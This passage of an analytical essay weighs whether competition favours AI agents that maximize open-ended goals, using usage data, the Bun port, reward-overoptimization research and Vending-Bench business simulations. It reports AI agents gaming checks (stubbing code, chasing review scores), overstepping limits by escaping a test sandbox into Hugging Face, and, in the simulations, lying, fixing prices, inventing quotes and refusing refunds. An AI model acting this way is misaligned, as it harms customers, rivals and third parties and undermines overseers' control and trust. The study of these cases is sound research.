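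For now, oversight doesn't seem to slow most firms down much. Two-thirds of the deployed agents can take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees pointed out that waiting five minutes for an agent is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Branwen's argument that human supervisors slow everything down is weak while firms compare their agents with people doing the whole job by hand. It would be stronger if a competitor's agents did the same work well without waiting for a human.

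## Have agents been given more open-ended goals since 2024?

Developers' usage records follow the same product from month to month, so they can show whether people are loosening the limits on their agents. The longest runs have grown longer, and people are approving fewer actions individually. The data on how loosely people set goals cover only one point in time, and there are only scattered examples of agents that have no stopping point or can spend money on their own. The usage records begin in late 2025, so any earlier change has to be judged from the products themselves.

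Open-endedness can mean that an agent runs for a long time without human involvement, that its user specifies the goal loosely, that it has no stopping condition, or that it is allowed to commit a lot of money, computing power or access. An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that watches a mailbox for urgent messages has no stopping condition, but its goal is specific and it spends almost nothing. Telling an agent to invest $10 million sensibly by Friday gives it a deadline, but leaves the goal vague and puts a lot of money at risk.

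In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles that a user can have, and give the same agent the same request for a research report in each:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help along the way.
- A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings but leaves the work to it.
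- An approver gets involved only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The developer can choose any of these roles for a given model. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. But the scale measures only how involved the user is. At the observer level, the agent still writes one report and stops, while a user at the operator level could use an assistant every day for years to increase profit.

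### How long agents run alone

The most direct data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January.

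Turn length rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. One explanation Anthropic offers for the later decline is that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. If so, hobby projects may have inflated the January peak, though the rise had started well before the holidays. Turn length can also understate delegation, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

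Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that they were watching the work instead of approving each step. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to let Claude act on its own from the start, and new users may simply have kept the default setting, which required approval.

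*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports later OpenAI data from Codex, the company's coding agent. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026.

This measure can rise just because people send more requests. If one request in a thousand is that large, someone who sends 20 a month has a 2 percent chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26 percent chance. Use per person would have had to grow about fifteenfold to explain the whole increase, so requests probably did get larger. But the sample was small and included only people who let OpenAI train on their data.

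Johnston and colleagues also found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day by running several agents at once, so these totals don't show how long any one agent worked alone. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

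METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons, which measure the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. These are often mistaken for data on how people use agents. Anthropic cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is how long the task would take a person and the second is how long Claude actually ran. METR also tests models without users who interrupt or real consequences for mistakes, so its results indicate what deployers could delegate, which may be far more than they do. Like the benchmarks of paid work, METR's tests leave out tasks without a recognizable finish, so even a horizon of a year would not show whether anyone gives agents open-ended goals.

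### Eleven days on a bounded task

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote most of it in the programming language Zig and kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks, many of which the language Rust prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He put the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimated that the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year.

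Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun, so he had a reason to present the project favorably. But the result is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison 2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

Throughout the port, Claude's goal was fixed. The new version of Bun had to behave like the old one, not be as good as possible. The port was ready to merge when it passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Those tests include over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

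No single agent had to work for 11 days, either. Each copy of Claude took a file or a batch of errors, and at least two others reviewed its changes. Sumner spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and let Claude fix the code. He was mostly a consultant, which is only the middle level of the five-role scale.

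Claude still needed supervision even with a clear goal. When the aim was to get all the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do what the function is meant to do. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Even the full test suite missed some problems, and the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port), which the team later fixed.

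After the port, the team set up a much smaller job with no end date. A program feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. This job could run for years longer than the port did, though each bug is a small, bounded task and Claude can't approve its own fixes.

### How loosely people set goals

The best evidence on goals is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the important decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures are averages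 over the seven months, so they can't show whether users gave up more control of the goal during that time.

A long run can follow from either a loose or a precise request. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. But it took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and only five for novices, and precise instructions were one of the signs of an expert. Longer runs could therefore mean that people are leaving more to the agent, or that they have learned to say exactly what they want.

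There is even less evidence on stopping conditions. In its February study, Anthropic grouped nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from customers' own agents. The groups with the most autonomy included agents that checked whether systems were healthy, watched email for urgent messages, and traded cryptocurrency for profit. None of this work has a natural end, but only the trading has a goal that rewards ever better results. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and the examples don't show how common such goals are.

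*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a research agent with an open-ended goal but limited authority. The agent starts choosing its own tasks once its user has been away for 30 minutes. In an overnight test, it could inspect files, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but it was not free to make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes to the system.

Giving an agent a whole business to run would be the clearest case of an open-ended goal, but good accounts of real cases are scarce. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) mentions a vending business run by a Claude agent. Over three weeks, people talked the agent into giveaways and zero prices until the business went broke. The example comes from a catalogue of failures, where a profitable business would not belong, so it can't show how often owners hand businesses to agents or how well the agents usually do.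 Simulated businesses allow fairer comparisons.

### What agents may spend and change

Most agents seem to work under some restriction. In the same sample of tool calls, Anthropic found that 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. The true level of human involvement is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a person. People were involved in 67 percent of the calls for the most complex work, compared with 87 percent for the simplest. There is no earlier sample to compare these figures with.

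The computing power that agents use has grown quickly in at least one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October, up 62 percent from September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, about double September's. OpenAI places no quantity limits on its staff's use of AI, so few other employers are likely to see similar figures. These figures measure only what the agents cost to run, and there seem to be none on whether deployers are giving agents more permission to sign contracts or move money.

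Consumers pay attention to these limits too. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to label 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Concerns about particular values focused disproportionately on the conditions around the agent's work, including what it cost, what it could access and when it had to ask permission. Users were least satisfied with how the agent accounted for resources, and only 35 percent of posts on that subject had the writer's main concern met. People who post on Reddit may be unusually enthusiastic or annoyed, and the posts don't show whether users were tightening or loosening their limits.

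### Products and the incidents of summer 2026

The products have mostly changed how much work a person can hand over at once. The 2024 releases that Feng and colleagues cite include Anthropic's early work on models that operate a computer and Google's Deep Research. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, at first only for programmers working at a command line, and later opened it to more users. OpenClaw followed in November 2025. By May 2026, Claude Code could run the repeating workflows that Sumner used for Bun. A user can give any of these products a task that ends, and the Bun port shows that even the most elaborate product works well on such a task.

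The clearest product change since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July continued this trend, though the break-in might have reversed it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change on August 7. In auto mode, the user no longer has to approve each action. An automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route. Anthropic reported that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's staff had told Willison that almost everyone at the company already worked this way.

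Auto mode makes users more like observers, though they can still interrupt. It gives the agent more practical authority without changing its goal. This is what one would expect if deployers find human approval slow, as Branwen argued, but don't particularly want agents that never finish.

It is harder to tell whether deployers themselves cut back. The OpenClaw data end in April and the Codex data in June, before the incidents. OpenAI's researchers used much more computing power in October than in September, but the company's response to the July incident may have lowered September's figure.

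Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined token use by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14 percent of the week's token use. Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as its share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

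Agents could have done more on Sundays even as Sunday's share fell, if total use grew by more than about 56 percent. The change happened over most of a year, so the July incidents can't explain all of it. An agent that spends Tuesday trying to increase profit would also look the same in these data as one that spends Tuesday fixing a bug.

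## When does further optimization cost more than it earns?

A deployer who cares only about profit may still want an agent to stop early. Extra work can make the real result worse, take more time than the improvement is worth, or lead the agent to do something that loses the deployer money or customers. Where such losses are common, premise 1 of the competitive argument fails, because the more ambitious agent delivers less value. The main objection is that the losses come from poor measurement and supervision, and that firms can improve both.

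### When a higher score means a worse result

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too hard for a proxy. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model (a network that scores answers) stood in for the human judges. Gao and colleagues trained other reward models to imitate its judgments and used those as proxies. Since they could also look up the large model's score for any answer, they could see where the proxy diverged from the "real" value.

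One way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would have written without any selection. The real value R followed the curve

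R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the value that optimization adds per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly the proxy begins to mislead. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the real value climbs to 2.5 at d = 5 and then falls. At d = 10 it is back to zero, where it was before optimization.

These values of α and β are only illustrative, and best-of-n selection would rarely reach d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for larger numbers well. With a worse proxy, the peak comes much sooner. If β is 0.2, it comes at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and moves it much further from the starting point. Its fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which falls more gently after the peak.

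Gao and colleagues think the value falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family with at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but later work has found the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

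OpenAI ran into this problem in a commercial product in 2025. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. Small-scale tests with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

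A deployed customer-service agent failed in a similar way. IBM found that it had started approving refunds outside company policy because it got good reviews for them, according to the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV, which summarized a CNBC article. Suppose that each improper refund cost the firm $40 and each good review brought in $15 of extra business. The agent's rating would rise while the firm lost $25 on each refund. The summary doesn't give the actual losses, and one case can't show how often this happens. Such failures may also go unnoticed for a while. According to Digital Today, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft told CNBC that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and that small errors build up.

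A limited goal would have reduced the damage without preventing it. An agent told to keep its average rating above 4.5 stars would have stopped giving money away once it reached that rating, but it might have given away a lot first. A firm could prevent the loss altogether by putting a ceiling on the agent's authority, so that it cannot approve a refund outside policy.

The same article describes a drinks producer whose AI system didn't recognize new holiday labels, treated them as an error and kept ordering more production, which left the firm with hundreds of thousands of surplus drinks. A satisficer could easily have done this too. If its goal was to make 50,000 cans and it couldn't recognize the ones it had made, it would have kept ordering more. Here too, a limit on the system's authority, such as a daily cap on orders, would have worked better than a limit on its goal.

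### When the search costs too much

Even an agent that measures value perfectly can search for too long. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) models an agent that seeks the largest total reward over a fixed number of periods. In each period, the agent tries a strategy without knowing its reward beforehand. If the reward meets the agent's threshold, the agent keeps that strategy and receives the same reward in every remaining period. Otherwise, it tries another strategy in the next period.

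The best acceptance threshold is provably finite and higher than the average reward. An agent earns just the average if it accepts anything, because it keeps the first option it tries, or if it accepts nothing, because it keeps drawing at random until time runs out.

When there are 100 periods and the rewards follow a bell curve, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. An agent with this threshold needs about 18 tries to find something acceptable and, by the model's formula, earns about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean per period. It earns about 1.2 if its threshold is one standard deviation too low, but only about 0.6 if the threshold is one standard deviation too high, because the agent then has a 63 percent chance of never finding anything good enough. In this example, being too ambitious reduces earnings more than twice as much as being too cautious by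 the same amount.

Because of this asymmetry, an agent that isn't sure what rewards are available should usually lean toward a lower threshold. Landgren and colleagues mention an exception from earlier work, in which uncertainty favors a higher threshold because searching teaches the agent what rewards are available. They also find that a penalty for each search lowers the best threshold, though it stays above the mean unless the penalty is too large for searching to be worthwhile. Simulated agents did much worse when they judged their rewards only against peers who were doing better, because they set thresholds they could never meet.

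This supports satisficers less than it may appear to, because a maximizer that accounts for the resources it uses in searching would choose the same threshold. The agent that loses in the model ignores those resources, and a competent developer would try not to build such an agent.

In the model, an agent also gives up its current strategy when it tries another. That assumption is reasonable for job offers, or for cheap flights that someone else may book. But an agent that writes advertisements can keep its best draft while it works on more. Aiming too high will waste time, but the agent can still use its best draft at the end, so the penalty is much smaller.

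Faster agents should have higher thresholds, too. In the model, the best threshold rises from about 1.6 with 100 periods to about 2.4 with 1,000. Suppose a firm changes its supplier once a year. If an agent can evaluate a supplier in a minute rather than a week, the firm can consider far more suppliers before the delay matters, so the threshold that suited its human buyers is now too low. Landgren and colleagues conjecture that the best threshold would be even higher with intelligent search than with the random search they modeled, because rare high rewards would be easier to find.

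### When an agent goes too far

An agent that pushes harder may be more likely to do something its deployer never wanted. Suppose that giving an agent more freedom earns a firm an extra $2,000 a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000, so the firm should restrain the agent. But if other people bear four-fifths of the damage, the firm's expected loss is $1,000, and it makes money on average by taking the risk.

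OpenAI's agents caused an incident of this kind in July 2026. While the company was testing several models' hacking skills, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." On either of two accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR, which studied the incident with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request, concluded in August that they seemed mostly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

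The agents went to extremes even though a test has a maximum score. An agent that aims for full marks but can't get them honestly has as much reason to cheat as a maximizer does. A lower threshold might have helped, but only if the agents could have met it by solving problems themselves. A ceiling on the goal therefore prevents overreach only if the agent can reach it by acceptable means, and a deployer may not know in advance how low to set it.

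Much of the commercial cost to OpenAI was lost time. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Hugging Face had to deal with an unprovoked break-in.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that in September OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Of these cases, this one best supports the view that overreach is bad for business, because a developer with a strong reason to sell a new model decided not to. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it still had a model to sell while it waited. A developer with nothing else to sell, or one about to lose its customers to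 a rival, might have decided differently.

The model was also at fault for exceeding its authority. Buyers who punish such faults create demand for agents that respect boundaries, but those agents can still be maximizers.

### Would better proxies and better checks bring the advantage back?

Someone who expects maximizers to win can accept that all of these losses are real and still argue that firms can buy better proxies and monitoring, then let their agents optimize harder again. In the example of the $5 million incident, monitoring that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the expected loss to $500, and the freer agent would then be worth having.

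The curve for best-of-n selection partly supports this. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles the value there, from 2.5 to 5. A firm that kept its agent at d = 5 would get only 3.75 and fall behind a rival that raised the limit. But a firm that removed the limit would overshoot the new peak as well, and at d = 20 its result would again be worth nothing. A better proxy makes it profitable to optimize further, but only up to a limit as long as β is above zero.

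Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β. Larger language models gained less from optimization because they started out better, but they didn't overoptimize more against the same proxy. This experiment compared only two sizes of language model. Gao and colleagues also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the proxy on fresh judgments during training would raise the final value.

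More data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy trained on M comparisons, in each of which a judge picks the better of two answers. They prove that the largest possible gain in real value grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, or d squared. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization can't add much, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. Leaving out constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the ceiling. The best amount of optimization grows slowly as well, in proportion to log M.

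To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest proxies, log M itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth would be slow under either one. The test used a model in place of human judges, as the 2022 experiments did, and the result covers only what a developer can learn from comparisons. The ceiling doesn't apply to a firm that has other information, such as sales, test results or repaired machines.

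The proof also gives the reply some support. Its proxy is the best estimate of each answer's value that the data allow, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected value, which levels off instead. With a proxy that good, a maximizer would waste effort past the ceiling but do no damage, as with a tax return that is already correct.

Real proxies fall short of this, and fixing a known flaw may not be enough. Rafailov and colleagues corrected for their models' tendency to write long answers, but the correction didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Aouad and colleagues point to other methods that do reduce the damage, including combining several reward models and, in work from 2025, treating uncertain scores pessimistically.

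A more capable agent may also learn to manipulate its proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to do this and that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Agents that attack another company, apparently to find out how a scorer works, are close to the manipulation they warned about. If agents keep getting better at finding flaws in proxies, a firm may have to improve its proxy just to keep the best stopping point where it is.

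The evidence on checking is mixed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a working check that it hadn't applied to these tests, which suggests that the loss was easy to avoid. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Better monitoring would do little to help if nobody responded to such warnings. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

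OpenAI's response is nonetheless close to the reply's prediction. The company plans to tighten security, expand monitoring (including of the models' written reasoning), speed up alignment work and improve how it handles incidents. It is trying to make capable agents safe to run, and the pause in training was temporary.

Other firms may find it harder to improve their checks. In a survey by IBM (2026), which sells tools for governing AI, 77 percent of organizations said AI adoption was outpacing their governance. IBM also found that the risk of incidents grew with AI use at organizations that relied on manual governance. The specialists in the CNBC article thought firms needed clear rules and limits on what agents may decide, rather than better AI.

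The reply is most convincing where a check captures nearly everything the deployer wants. A Go program that wins more games is better at Go, so overoptimization can't set in. The reply is less convincing for customer service, advice or management, where the damage may appear a year later as lost trust. Firms in these fields have a selfish reason to limit their agents, but only while good measurement costs more than it brings in. A shop that could earn another $3,000 a year from a harder-working service agent won't spend $50,000 on a better measure of customer satisfaction. A software vendor that serves 10,000 such shops might well pay for one, and then every shop would have a reason to raise its agent's limit.

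## Do AI agents told to maximize profit outperform restrained ones?

The cost of restraint to a deployer is easier to measure in a simulated business, where every agent starts with the same money and has the same kinds of customers and suppliers. In the best-known simulation, agents that lie and fix prices have not reliably earned more than agents that don't. But all of these agents were told to maximize profit. They differed in skill and in what they were willing to do for money, so the results are better evidence about honest maximizers than about satisficers.

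### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for one simulated year. The agent looks for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

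The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. The instructions make maximizing profit its primary goal and tell it to "do whatever it takes". The goal is open-ended, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early, and a good reputation is worth nothing to it after the last day.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score. In the July 2026 games, they could also report each other to management, which sent the same automatic reply to every report and never intervened.

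### What each model earned and did

The balances below are averages of five or six solo runs, from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The descriptions of conduct draw on both versions of the test.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, misled rivals, lied about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Fixed prices, invented quotes, paid no refunds |
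| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Started price-fixing, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices, invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces |
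| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

Honest agents finished both at the top and near the bottom of this ranking. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie. GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices, but it finished ahead of only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, neither of which made the leaderboard's top ten. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, came second.

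Price-fixing can't explain any of the solo balances, because a solo agent has no rivals to fix prices with. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate. All of that happened in the Arena, while the average of about $8,000 comes from separate runs in which Opus 4.6 was alone.

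Across the next versions of Claude, earnings don't consistently rise as honesty falls either. Most of the failures listed in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) are plain incompetence, though its subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", could suggest that good behavior caused the poor results. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its rivals' and kept the price there after sales stopped.

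Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and gained nothing from it. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it finished last. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

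Opus 5 then set a solo record of $11,182 in July, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245. The leaderboard gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two averages, so there may be no real difference. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5. It had given up price-fixing, which it considered and rejected about thirty times, but that can't explain the lower earnings because this comparison is also between solo runs.

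### When the agents compete

The Arena is a closer test of the competitive argument because agents gain sales partly at each other's expense. GPT-5.5 earned more there than Opus 4.7, even though it refunded every customer who asked and Opus 4.7 refunded none. GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels, but in the later games against Fable 5, it turned down every invitation to collude.

The $11,182 is Opus 5's solo average, although TechRepublic's account of the July games, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), attributes it to a year of competition. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing another outlet's report, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

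Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once offered to end a price war while planning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable items. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week. The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, also showed little restraint. It proposed that nobody sell a certain drink below $2.15, and then sold it for $2.14.

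A $400 gap over a few games is too small to prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better competitor, but it counts against the view that the most ruthless agent wins easily. Opus 5 broke far more agreements, paid almost no refunds and used its position as a wholesaler to put pressure on rivals' prices, yet it finished with no more money than Sol.

In September, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Together the three agents earned about $26,600 per game, compared with about $17,600 for the three in July. A working cartel should raise its members' combined profit, but the July agents kept breaking their agreements. The September agents may also have been better at running a shop.

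On average, no agent in either set of games went broke. Even Kimi K3 finished with more than six times its starting money. This fits Simon's point that firms can survive without maximizing profit. But the games simulate one year with fixed rivals, so they don't show what happens when the richest competitor spends its profits on more machines.

### How much does misconduct earn?

In the July figures, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both are totals for the six games, refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol roughly $108 more per game than Opus 5, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. An honest agent could easily make up that difference by keeping its machine better stocked.

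Lying to suppliers can be worth more. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Saving 35 cents each on 3,000 sodas would come to $1,050, or about 11 percent of what Opus 5.5 earned in an average year.

Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, partly by inventing quotes from other suppliers. Some of the gap in their earnings may therefore come from Opus 4.7's dishonesty, though this is hard to separate from its negotiating skill. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than either without inventing anything, so an agent can get good prices in other ways. Andon Labs notes that the best models either negotiate persistently or find better suppliers, and that they keep working at a steady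 rate all year.

The simulation probably makes misconduct more profitable than it would be in a real business. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because it saw no clear penalty. A real customer might dispute the charge with her bank or complain to the owner of the building. A supplier who discovered a lie might then demand payment in advance, and price-fixing is a crime in the United States. The expected cost of such penalties depends on who is liable for what an agent does and how often anyone catches its misconduct.

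In real businesses, agents also deal with people who want something from them. In the real vending business mentioned earlier, Claude went broke because people talked it into giving things away. A tough agent that refused false refund claims could earn more there than a generous one, even if both were honest.

Many of the agents suspect that they are in a simulation, which can make them more or less restrained. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of the later Fable 5.2, which remembered reading a paper about the test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed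 orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Someone who saw only its small orders and modest profit might mistake it for a satisficer.

### Training a model to win over an audience

Comparing different models can't separate the effects of restraint and skill, but comparing one model before and after training comes closer. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, also played by a language model. The audience compared competing messages and explained which it preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the writing models to predict what the audience would think.

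Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In the election task, votes rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

These results support the worry that selection for success can weaken restraint without anyone intending it, but they are weaker evidence that deception caused the success. Suppose that 10 pitches in 100 were deceptive before training. A 14 percent rise would bring that to 11.4, and the additional 1.4 pitches would each have to sell several times as much as an honest one to account for a 6.3 percent rise in total sales. Most of the gain could instead have come from better writing, with some deception learned along the way. If so, a developer could try to train out the deception and keep most of the sales.

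The audience in the experiment also couldn't return a product that didn't match its description. A pitch that wins a sale but leads to a return is a case of overoptimization, and a firm that trained its model on sales minus returns would reward deception less.

### Less effort sometimes earned more

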